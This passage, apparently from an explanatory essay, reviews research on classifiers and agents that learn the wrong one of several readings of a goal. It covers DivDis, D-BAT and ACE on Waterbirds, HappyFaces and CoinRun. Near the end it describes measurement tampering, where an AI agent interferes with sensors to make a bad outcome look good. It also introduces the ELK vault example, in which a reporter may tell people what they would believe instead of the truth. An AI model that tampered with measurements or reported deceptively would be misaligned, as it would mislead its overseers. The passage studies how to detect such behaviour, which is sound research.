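Pagliardini and colleagues argued that mutual information is the wrong measure. If the unlabelled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass, a correct animal classifier and a correct background classifier always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then a full bit, so DivDis penalises them as heavily as two identical heads. The researchers demonstrated this with points in a square, where one coordinate represented the right feature and the other the misleading one. Minimising mutual information produced a diagonal boundary that mixed the two coordinates, while maximising disagreement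 recovered the boundary based on the right feature.

But D-BAT can run into the problem that Lee and colleagues described. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when a network can tell the unlabelled data from the training data more easily than it can learn another feature, because it can then behave differently on the unlabelled data. They found that larger networks did this more readily, and used much smaller weights on the agreement loss for them, down to one millionth. So when two classifiers disagree completely, they may be using different features, or one may have reversed the other's rule, and their answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

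### What the experiments found

Waterbirds is a standard test of whether backgrounds mislead image classifiers. Its creators pasted pictures of land birds and water birds onto land and water scenes, so that about 95% of the training birds have the usual background. Lee and colleagues removed the other 5%, so the background perfectly predicted the label. They did the same with pairs of attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and with MultiNLI, a language task in which words such as "never" tend to accompany one of the three labels.

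The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, a method's accuracy on the combination of label and misleading feature it handles worst. The middle column gives the better result from JTT and Group DRO, two methods designed for weaker correlations.

| Label and misleading feature | Ordinary training | Better of JTT and Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
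| Mouth open, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup, big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| Sentence relation, negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

An ensemble of two ordinary networks scored 34.8% on the altered Waterbirds data. Using labels to pick the better network raised that only to 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ rather than from the selection.

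With only 4 labelled examples from the new setting, DivDis did better on the altered Waterbirds and CelebA data than two other methods did with 128. One of those methods added the examples to the training set, and the other used them to retrain a network's last layer. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis because it also had a large set of unlabelled images from the new setting, though such images are usually much cheaper than labels.

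The advantage was smaller on the original Waterbirds data, where 5% of the training birds break the pattern. JTT scored 86.7% and DivDis 85.6% when the developers tuned each method using the worst group's accuracy. When they used only average accuracy, JTT fell to 62.5% and DivDis to 81.0%. On the original CelebA task, DivDis scored 55.0% with both kinds of tuning, far below JTT's best of 81.1% but above the 40.6% JTT scored when tuned on average accuracy.

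DivDis modestly improved the detection of collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the detection score from 0.717 to 0.737, where guessing scores 0.5. Another method that used the same unlabelled images scored 0.721. Lee and colleagues had also chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half of them showed a drain, which required knowing about the drains beforehand.

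D-BAT's results depended strongly on how well the unlabelled data matched the test. On the stacked digits and vehicles from the simplicity-bias experiments, ordinary training scored 50.0% when only the photograph gave the right answer. D-BAT scored 73.3% with unlabelled images from the test distribution, but 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats. On a large tumour dataset, ordinary training was 80.3% accurate at an unfamiliar hospital. D-BAT was 93.1% accurate with unlabelled images from that hospital and 88.8% accurate with images from a different one.

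Two heads can't represent four hypotheses. One test of DivDis used images that each combined four small pictures, any of which predicted the label in training. With four heads, DivDis found rules that scored 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4% when each picture in turn was the only informative one. The 53.4% was for the hardest picture and is barely better than guessing, although a network trained directly on that picture reached 68.7%. With only two heads, the scores for the three harder pictures were lower.

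### When exceptions are rare

The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled examples in which two features that always occurred together in training do not occur together. It is 50% in Waterbirds, where half of the birds in the validation and test sets have the unusual background by design, but real cows are on sand much less often.

Suppose the mix rate is 10%, half of the animals are cows and half of the backgrounds are grass. A perfect animal head and a perfect background head both answer "cow" for 45% of the photographs and both answer "camel" for another 45%. They give each of the two mixed pairs of answers for 5%. If the heads were independent, each of the four combinations would have a probability of 0.25, so the mutual information is

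0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

The two correct heads therefore incur more than half of the largest possible penalty. If the background head stayed the same, the other head would have to disagree with it on 50% of the photographs to bring the penalty to zero. The right answers differ from the background head's on only 10%, so the other head would have to mislabel at least 40% of the photographs.

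The labelled data push in the opposite direction, because most of the unlabelled photographs look just like the training ones. But the penalty can be stronger. Lee and colleagues set its weight, λ₁, to 10 for most datasets. Cross-entropy is normally measured in nats, and 0.53 bits is about 0.37 nats, so the penalty on the two correct heads is about 3.7. If one head learned nothing and answered 50–50 to everything, the penalty would be zero and that head's cross-entropy would be only 0.69, so the total loss would be lower than for the correct pair. Training might not find that solution, since in practice the heads fit the labelled data before they separate.

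The next table shows how the two correct heads fare at other mix rates. DivDis penalises shared information, and D-BAT penalises agreement.

| Mix rate | Information shared by the correct heads | Photographs on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 25% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0% |

DivDis suits a mix rate of 50%, and D-BAT suits a rate of 100%. Neither suits the low rates you would expect if exceptions are rare. A smaller weight on the penalty would limit the damage, but it would also weaken the pressure to find the animal rule.

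### A critique of both methods

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this result for points in a square. They assumed that the first classifier had learned the misleading coordinate and derived what the second would learn. At a mix rate of 50%, a version of DivDis found the right boundary, while D-BAT's loss produced the exact opposite of the first classifier, and so got even the training points wrong. At 100%, D-BAT found the right boundary, while the version of DivDis found a diagonal one.

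Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix rate in the stacked images of digits and vehicles. Each method did best at the rate the theory predicted, and accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Changing the number of heads or the weight of the penalty didn't make up the loss. In all of these tests, they scored each method by its best head, so the drop came from failing to learn a good hypothesis, not from choosing the wrong one.

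The choice of network mattered almost as much. On the altered Waterbirds data and on a set of 65 kinds of household and office objects, the best pretrained network scored 10 to 20 points higher than the next best. No network was best on both datasets, and a network's accuracy on ImageNet poorly predicted its performance on them.

Adding hypotheses beyond two didn't help, which suggests that the problem isn't having too few. With its second-best network on the altered Waterbirds data, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, and its performance fell with many more, such as 64. D-BAT stayed at 57.1% for every number of hypotheses from two to five.

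Adding more hypotheses may not help. Suppose the unlabelled set has two photographs, a cow on sand and a camel on grass, and three heads all fit the training data. The background head predicts "camel, cow", another predicts "camel, camel" and the third predicts "cow, cow". Any two of them disagree on at least half of the photographs, as the method requires, but none gets more than one right. Benoit and colleagues proved that for any number *n* of unlabelled examples with two labels, there can be 2*n* − 1 hypotheses that all differ this much from one another and are all no better than guessing. Something else has to steer training toward sensible hypotheses, and in practice this is the network's design and its earlier training.

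D-BAT's performance also depends on the combination of network and unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and built two unlabelled sets. With one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and ResNet18, a standard image network, scored 56.7%. With the other, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%. The two designs tend to learn different misleading rules, and D-BAT works only if the unlabelled data contradict the rule its first network learned.

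This is awkward for anyone who wants to detect splintering in a concept they don't yet understand. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate and blending the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable rate. Both require some idea of which features might stop occurring together. Someone who already suspects that the network relies on the background can look for cows on sand directly.

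### Doing without unlabelled target data

Several researchers have tried to avoid collecting unlabelled images from the new setting. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generated the images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. They trained it only on images in which the features always matched, yet it sometimes combined the features in new ways, much as a model that had seen only cows on grass and camels on sand might produce a cow on sand. This happened mainly in the middle of training. Early on, the pictures were too poor to be useful, and later the model reproduced the combinations it had seen.

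Scimeca and colleagues then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree about the generated pictures, using five different measures of disagreement. Without this step, every network relied on the easiest feature. At best, 11% of the networks trained on simple shapes switched from colour, the easiest feature, to another. On two collections of faces, 23% switched away from ethnicity and 9% from pale skin, compared with 38% and 14% when the networks trained on real images with mixed features. DivDis's mutual information penalty did worse than the best measures, at 6%, 2% and 0% on the three sets of generated pictures. In the face ensemble where 23% of networks switched, average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.0% to 81.6%.

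These shares are small if the aim is to replace the original classifier. They are more encouraging for detecting conflicts, because a few networks that use another feature could reveal that the label has more than one reading. But an alarm would have to go off when only a small minority of the networks disagree, which makes false alarms more likely.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, used no extra images and instead trained the networks to disagree about the training images that were hardest for the ensemble. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, an ensemble of five scored 43.0%, compared with 37.9% for a single network and 36.3% for a DivDis ensemble. DivDis and D-BAT hardly diversified on this scale. On slightly distorted photographs, five D-BAT networks gave an average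 of only 1.04 different answers per image, and DivDis did no better. Hard training images can't always replace a cow on sand, because if the background predicts every training label perfectly, none of the images may be hard for a classifier that uses the background.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with DivDis, drops the disagreement penalty. It puts 100 heads on a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. To keep the heads' predictions different, it adds the output of a different fixed, random network to each head. It then counts each head's errors on a few labelled examples from a particular user or task, and weights the head in proportion to exp(−errors). A head with no errors gets about 150 times the weight of one with five.

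On a benchmark for reward models, the plain average of the heads scored 87.1%, slightly below the original model's 88.4%. Reweighting the heads with ten labels for each type of task raised this to 89.7%, and the best possible weights would have reached 93.1%. Reweighting did not help on four other datasets where the inputs themselves had changed. The paper attributes this to the heads having captured differences in people's preferences, but not the behaviour needed for the new inputs. Reweighting also does nothing if all the heads learn the same function, and the paper does not guarantee that they will differ.

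### Disagreement as an alarm

Most of these experiments measured whether one of the heads was right, rather than how well the heads detect a conflict. Training heads to disagree also makes their disagreement harder to interpret, because they may disagree about a photograph because the loss rewarded it, whereas two ordinary networks disagree because of what they learned from the labels.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT as a detector by training networks on five classes of small photographs while making the networks disagree about five other classes. On pictures from another collection, ordinary ensembles often gave one label a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar images fell only from 92% to 91.2%. The test shows that D-BAT detects novelty well, but not that it detects conflict, because the unfamiliar pictures did not combine known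 features in new ways.

Too much diversity can make the number of different answers nearly useless as a warning sign. In the version of Rubinstein and colleagues' ensemble that was best at detecting distorted photographs, the five networks gave five different answers to almost every image, including ordinary ones. Only a finer score based on the networks' probabilities separated ordinary photographs from slightly distorted ones, averaging 3.98 for the ordinary photographs and 4.16 for the distorted ones. The number of answers was more useful in a version tuned to detect unfamiliar kinds of object, where it averaged 1.36 for ordinary photographs and more than 4 for unfamiliar ones.

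A better signal may be how much disagreement the training data allow. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to stay correct on familiar data while disagreeing about a new sample, and uses the result to test whether the data have changed harmfully. A classifier can't dispute many photographs that resemble the labelled ones without also getting labelled ones wrong, but it can dispute photographs of cows on sand. It could dispute photographs of lorries just as freely, so a positive result could mean either a conflict between hypotheses or mere novelty.

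## Smiling faces and a misplaced coin: generating both readings of a goal

HappyFaces is a collection of captioned portraits for testing whether an algorithm can find two rules that fit the same labels. Aligned AI, where Armstrong went after Oxford, released it in 2022 and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled portraits, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD", so a classifier could use either the expression or the caption. The developers might have wanted an emotion detector or a text reader, so neither rule is wrong, and an algorithm has to learn both to score well.

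### The HappyFaces benchmark

Besides the labelled portraits, the algorithm gets unlabelled ones that include all four combinations of face and caption, with nothing to indicate which combination each image has. Its two classifiers are then scored on a validation set with equal numbers of each combination, and Aligned AI kept back a similar set for a final test.

The mix rate here is the share of unlabelled images whose face and caption conflict. Separating the two features is harder when this rate is low, so Aligned AI set two targets that reward success at low rates. One is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate. The other is the average accuracy over mix rates from 0% to 30%, calculated as the area under a curve and scaled so that a perfect algorithm scores 1.

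An algorithm can score 0.75 without separating the features. If both of its classifiers rely on the caption, the one meant to classify captions is always right and the one meant to classify faces is right half the time, for an average of 0.75. Two classifiers that get the matching images right and guess on the rest also average 0.75.

Aligned AI compared DivDis, which works best at mix rates near 50%, with two versions of its own method, then unpublished. The best published results were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and 0.903 for the range from 0% to 30%, which are about 70% and 61% of the way from 0.75 to 1.

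As with DivDis, a person can then choose between the two classifiers by labelling one conflicting image, such as an unsmiling face captioned "HAPPY". A novelty detector might flag the same image for labelling, but the answer would determine only that image's label.

This works only if one of the two classifiers is right. Suppose the developers wanted the label "happy" only when both the face and the caption were happy. They would label the unsmiling face "sad", so the system would keep the expression classifier, which would then mislabel every smiling face captioned "SAD".

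### Which features come apart

Armstrong drew a more general lesson from this work and explained it on AXRP with a simpler task. Each image shows one handwritten digit above another. A pair of zeros is labeled "zero", and a pair of ones is labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of the top zero, would also be enough to classify the images, so the labels fit hundreds of rules.

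Unlabelled images narrow down which of these rules are worth considering. If many of them show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits. If they instead show digits whose left and right halves don't match, it is between left and right. The labelled images are the same in both cases, so they don't determine on their own how many rival readings a system should keep.

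This supplies some of the guidance that Armstrong's formal definition lacked. If two features always coincide in the new data, the system can ignore the difference between them. But features can differ in ways that don't matter. If the unlabelled images were collected later than the labelled ones, for example, the system would still need another reason to reject a rule that reverses after a certain date.

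### Holtman's clustering objection

Holtman commented that the benchmark no longer looked to him like an out-of-distribution problem. It reminded him of *clustering*, a standard task in which an algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups. He suggested a simple way to build the two classifiers:

1. Sort the unlabelled images into four clusters.
2. Use the labelled images to identify the two clusters that also occur there. Call the one labelled "happy" A and the one labelled "sad" B.
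3. Call the remaining clusters C and D. One classifier labels A and C "happy" and B and D "sad". The other labels A and D "happy" and B and C "sad".

Holtman didn't expect this approach to win any contest, because its first step doesn't use the labelled images. Those images show what two of the clusters look like, and a more specialised algorithm could use them. He added that if plain clustering did badly on the benchmark, this might be a sign that preparing for every possible split in a model takes more than two classifiers.

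Holtman's recipe also shows that the benchmark leaves out two of the four ways to label C and D, although all four fit the labelled images. His two classifiers give C and D opposite labels. The other two options are to label both "happy", so that either a smile or a happy caption is enough, or to label both "sad", so that an image needs both to count as happy. The benchmark excludes these because people find expression and caption the more natural features.

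Aligned AI replied to a different comment, in which someone had asked how to stop contestants from cropping the captions out of the images. It said that cropping would be cheating, because it relies on a person's knowledge of the features. Holtman agreed that it would be cheating in a benchmark, but said he would want a company selling him a safety system to build in that kind of knowledge. Aligned AI replied that HappyFaces was a toy model of a tool for monitoring systems after deployment. Engineers who knew the subject would train and watch the main system, and the tool would help them when that system's features splintered unexpectedly. Holtman thought this was a good framing.

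That reply doesn't answer the clustering objection. But clustering isn't necessarily a problem if it works, and the method Armstrong and his collaborators later published also depends on data that form clusters.

### How ACE works

The method is ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for classifiers with two labels. Like DivDis, it trains two heads on the same labelled data and uses unlabelled data to make them differ. But it rewards disagreement only on the small share of unlabelled examples where the heads already disagree most. The developers choose this share, which should be no larger than the true mix rate.

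For images like those in HappyFaces, the steps would be:

1. Train both heads to fit the labelled images.
2. For each unlabelled image, calculate the probability of each kind of disagreement. If the heads give "happy" probabilities of p₁ and p₂, these are p₁(1 − p₂) and (1 − p₁)p₂.
3. For each kind of disagreement, select the *k* images with the highest probability.
4. On the selected images, train the heads as if that disagreement were correct. For the first kind, this means training head 1 to answer "happy" and head 2 to answer "sad". Ignore the other unlabelled images.
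5. Repeat the selection with each new batch of images.

If A and B are the images selected for the two kinds of disagreement, the loss on the unlabelled data is

(1/k) Σ_A [−log p₁ − log(1 − p₂)] + (1/k) Σ_B [−log(1 − p₁) − log p₂]

Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabelled images. With an assumed mix rate of at least 10%, split evenly between the two kinds, *k* is 5% of 64, rounded down to 3. They gradually increased the assumed rate from zero during training so the heads would start with the clearest cases.

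Suppose head 1 gives a smiling face captioned "SAD" a 60% chance of being happy, and head 2 gives it 30%. The first kind of disagreement then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For a smiling face captioned "HAPPY", to which both heads give 95%, the probability is 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, so ACE would select the mismatched image first. The mismatched image contributes 0.87 to the sum at the start and 0.10 once the heads reach 95% and 5%. The other image contributes nothing, so the heads can keep agreeing about it. ACE can thus turn a small accidental difference between the heads into two distinct rules, but only if the difference is on the right images to begin with.

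ACE can work at low mix rates because it selects only some of the images. At these rates, DivDis and D-BAT penalise even a perfect expression classifier and a perfect caption classifier. ACE would select only images on which these two classifiers disagree, and because both are certain of their answers, their loss would be zero, the lowest possible. Daniels and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the assumed rate for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true one. If the developers assumed a mix rate of 50% when the true rate was 10%, ACE would select 16 images of each kind from a batch of 64, although only about three of each exist. It would then train the heads to disagree about images on which they should agree.

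A loss of zero doesn't guarantee that the heads have learned sensible rules because, as with D-BAT, one head can reverse the other's rule on the unlabelled images. Daniels and colleagues list disagreement based on unrelated features as one of two fundamental limitations. They suggest adding techniques that make the network represent labelled and unlabelled images more similarly, which would make it harder for a head to tell them apart.

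They also expect ACE to favour sensible rules because of where it places the boundary between the two labels. Making the heads confident about the selected images moves those images away from each head's boundary, so the boundary tends to end up where there are few images. If human concepts also have their boundaries in such gaps, ACE should tend to find those concepts. This is close to Holtman's picture of four clusters. ACE should work less well when the data have no clear gaps.

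### Tests of ACE

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets in which two features always matched in the labelled data. Three were artificial: points in a grid, digits stacked on pictures of clothing, and digits stacked on vehicles. The others were the altered Waterbirds data, celebrity photographs in which every woman was blonde and every man dark-haired, and a language task in which negation words always accompanied one label. They varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and measured how well the heads had learned both features. They used test labels to decide which head to score on which feature, so the results show whether the heads learned the two rules but not how a user would tell the heads apart.

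With an assumed rate of at least 10%, ACE was the best method at a true rate of 10%, but its results got worse as the true rate increased, even though the assumption still held. This is probably because a low assumed rate affects fewer images, so more wrong pairs of rules can also reach a low loss. With an assumed rate of at least 50%, ACE was the best method at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. DivDis had its best results at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, which agrees with Benoit and colleagues' earlier findings.

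ACE also requires information about how the conflicts are split between the two kinds of mismatch. Blond men are so rare in the celebrity photographs that the two kinds occur in a ratio of 49 to 1. For such datasets, Daniels and colleagues selected the most likely disagreements overall instead of an equal number of each kind. That version did better on the three unbalanced datasets and worse on the three balanced ones.

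They also tried the original Waterbirds data, in which a few labelled birds have the unusual background. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
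| ACE, at least 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, at least 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is within the variation between runs, but its lead on backgrounds is large. The background score matters even though the intended task is classifying birds, because a system that has to report a conflict needs both rules. DivDis's 67.7% is well below the 85.6% that Lee and colleagues reported on the same data. This may be partly because Daniels and colleagues chose the settings without labels for the new inputs.

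They could do this because ACE's loss on held-out data almost perfectly predicted its accuracy. The same loss can help developers estimate the mix rate, which is how often two rules conflict. They run ACE repeatedly, assuming a higher mix rate each time. The loss should stay about the same until the assumed rate passes the true one, then rise because the data contains too few real conflicts to match the assumed rate. The estimate is the highest rate tested before the loss rises.

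This part of the work comes closest to detecting splintering, since an estimate well above zero would suggest that the label has more than one reading in the new data. The signal was very strong on the artificial images and moderately strong on the photographs. But Daniels and colleagues picked the cut-off for "worse" using the true mix rates and test results, and the procedure takes many training runs. They name sensitivity to the assumed rate as their other fundamental limitation. An estimate above zero could also be a false alarm if the heads had found an irrelevant difference between the new and old images.

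### Measurement tampering

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on inputs where a mistake would hide a bad outcome. In *measurement tampering*, an AI agent makes a bad outcome look good by interfering with the sensors meant to detect it. A detector has trusted data, in which the measurements are always accurate, and untrusted data, in which the agent may have tampered with them. "The outcome was good" and "the measurements look good" have the same labels in the trusted data and conflict in about 10% of the untrusted data.

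Because the agent never tampers when the outcome really is good, ACE needs only one kind of disagreement, in which one head outputs "good" and the other outputs "bad". A person also doesn't have to choose between the heads, since the one that outputs "bad" must be the one tracking the outcome.

The researchers tested the methods on two datasets from an earlier benchmark, one of computer programs about guarding a diamond and one of generated stories, using small language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They scored how well each method separated genuine good outcomes from faked ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ACE came within 0.01 of the best method on the diamond data, and on the stories it clearly beat DivDis and two simple baselines. The best method on both datasets, which scored 0.985 and 0.961, trains a classifier to recognise cases where several measurements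 contradict one another. This can happen when an agent tampers with some sensors and misses others.

ACE didn't use those contradictions or any of the untrusted measurements. So it could be more useful against an agent that tampers too carefully to leave contradictions, though the experiment didn't include such an agent. The untrusted cases were also generally harder than the trusted ones, and Daniels and colleagues warn that this may lead the heads to disagree about cases without any tampering.

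### The misplaced coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it for the best-known experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same rewards in training as getting the coin.

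Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to fix it. Both remedies give the agent correct rewards in levels where the two goals differ at least slightly, so they help only if someone has thought to vary the coin's position.

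Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the agent had learned different wrong goals. The agent has an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic gave its highest values next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference. To test whether the actor was heading for the wall or just going right, the researchers made the wall passable. The actor went through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving the place the critic valued most. Comparing the two parts could therefore reveal a conflict, but only between two wrong readings of the reward, since neither part had learned that the coin mattered.

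The agent's behaviour gave no sign that anything was wrong. In a separate test on simple grids, Langosco and colleagues used an agent's path to calculate the probability that it was pursuing some goal rather than following a fixed set of responses. The probability was 0.9999 both for an agent heading for the right square and for one heading for the wrong square, but 0.07 for an agent that had memorised its moves. So a test for goal-directed behaviour can identify an incompetent agent, but it can't detect that a competent agent has the wrong goal.

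### ACE in CoinRun

In 2023, Armstrong and four colleagues tested ACE on this problem in *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, for 200 million time steps. The ACE agent started from the same kind of training levels and then went through several further stages:

1. It learned which situations in the training levels led to a reward. Each situation consisted of the last two images of the game, since the character has momentum, and a grey bar whose shade indicated the latest action.
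2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the first 50 time steps of each. It received no rewards there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old rewards and produced two candidate reward functions. One matched reaching the right-hand end and the other matched getting the coin.
4. A person saw one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the one with the coin. This is one bit of information.
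5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate's estimates as its reward.

In another version, no human chose between the two candidates, and the agent maximised their average. The researchers compared both versions with the standard agent and with a baseline that always moved or jumped to the right. They tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above baseline |
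|---|---|---|
| Always right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Without the baseline, 59.13% might look like partial success. An agent that runs to the right bumps into many coins on the way, and the standard agent's small advantage could come entirely from surviving longer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires "low reward" but doesn't formally specify what counts as low. In this game, it seems reasonable to call a score low if it is close to that of an agent that ignores the coin.

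Individual levels support the same interpretation. In one, both agents jumped over the coin and reached the right-hand wall. The standard agent stayed there, jumping up and down, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. The 100,000 extra training steps are unlikely to explain much of the difference, because they amount to 0.05% of the 200 million the standard agent received.

The paper describes ACE's result as more than a fourfold improvement, which refers to the gain over the baseline. The ACE agent got the coin in about 21% more levels than the standard agent and still missed it in 28% of levels. The researchers didn't report a score for an agent trained with real rewards in the new levels, so it's hard to tell whether the remaining failures came from a poor estimate of the reward or from the difficulty of the game.

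The result also depended heavily on the person's choice. ACE exposed the ambiguity, as a detector should, and the two images made the question easy to answer. But one bit can only separate two candidate goals, and the researchers had fixed the number of candidates at two in advance. The passable-wall experiment suggests at least one more. In ordinary levels the wall is always at the right-hand end, so 50 such levels could not have separated "go right" from "go to the wall", just as matching digits can't separate the top digit from the bottom one. That did no harm here because both goals were wrong.

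Outsiders could not check how the 2023 system worked, because the paper calls ACE a proprietary algorithm and doesn't describe how it produced the two candidates. An earlier post by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman also left out technical details. It applied Aligned AI's technology to an old story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather, and a reader who asked for the details was told they would come in a later paper. The 2025 paper published a loss function, but only for classifiers, and it didn't return to CoinRun or HappyFaces, so it isn't clear whether the published method would reproduce either result. Armstrong, Gorman, Daniels and Maranhão worked on both ACE papers, so the second isn't an independent test of the first.

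### Later experiments in mazes

If correct rewards are available in the unusual levels, *regret* can also be used to find those levels. Regret is the difference between the most reward an agent could have got in a level and the reward it got. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner has high regret only in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that look for levels with high regret and give the agent more practice on them. High regret can reveal a conflict between goals even if nobody has named the wrong goal in advance.

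With ordinary training, the mouse reliably went for the cheese only when about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest method could also edit mazes and was given the best possible reward for each one. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

The best possible reward is usually unknown, so the methods have to estimate it from the agent's past successes. This went wrong in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels had many chests and few keys, so the mouse learned to value keys for their own sake. In levels with many keys and few chests, it seldom did well by chance, so the estimates were unreliable, and the editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. ACE avoids this problem because it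 needs no rewards in the new levels, but it does need a person or another source of information to choose between the candidates.

More recently, researchers have tried to predict which goal an agent will have learned, without waiting for it to fail. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on a different object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. A pair such as a blue cross and a red ring forces an agent trained on red crosses to choose between shape and colour.

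The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. This suggests we can't rely on an agent to hesitate or behave erratically when its goal becomes ambiguous.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Brown and Young built a simple model of this, in which training on an object raises the value of other objects according to how many features they share and how easily the network learns each feature. For example, suppose shape has a weight of 4 and colour a weight of 1. After training on red crosses, a blue cross has 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring has 1/5, so the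 agent will usually choose the blue cross. The full model also allows one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 parameters shared across 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters of its own. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

Developers could use such a model to predict which reading of a goal an agent has probably adopted, and so decide which situations to check first. But people have to list the relevant features beforehand, and the weights may not apply to another game. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and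 trained each agent only once.

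## The diamond and the cameras: two ways to answer a question

In CoinRun, a person could pick the right reward from two images because the coin was visible. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a harder case, where two readings of a task differ only over something people can't see. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment.

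### A vault guarded by an AI

In their example, an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate all the vault's machinery. The AI contains a *predictor*, a network that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

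A video of a diamond on its pedestal may look identical whether the diamond is there or a thief has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. But a predictor that correctly forecasts the video after a theft must have taken the swap or the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, and the problem is to get the AI to report it. They didn't want to rely on adding cameras, because that might stop working once the AI's plans became complicated enough, and it would leave people competing with their own security system.

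They start by giving the predictor a second head, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases they can't follow. At least two kinds of reporter would fit this training perfectly. One is the *direct translator*, which puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, and the other is the *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video.

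| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief left a convincing fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

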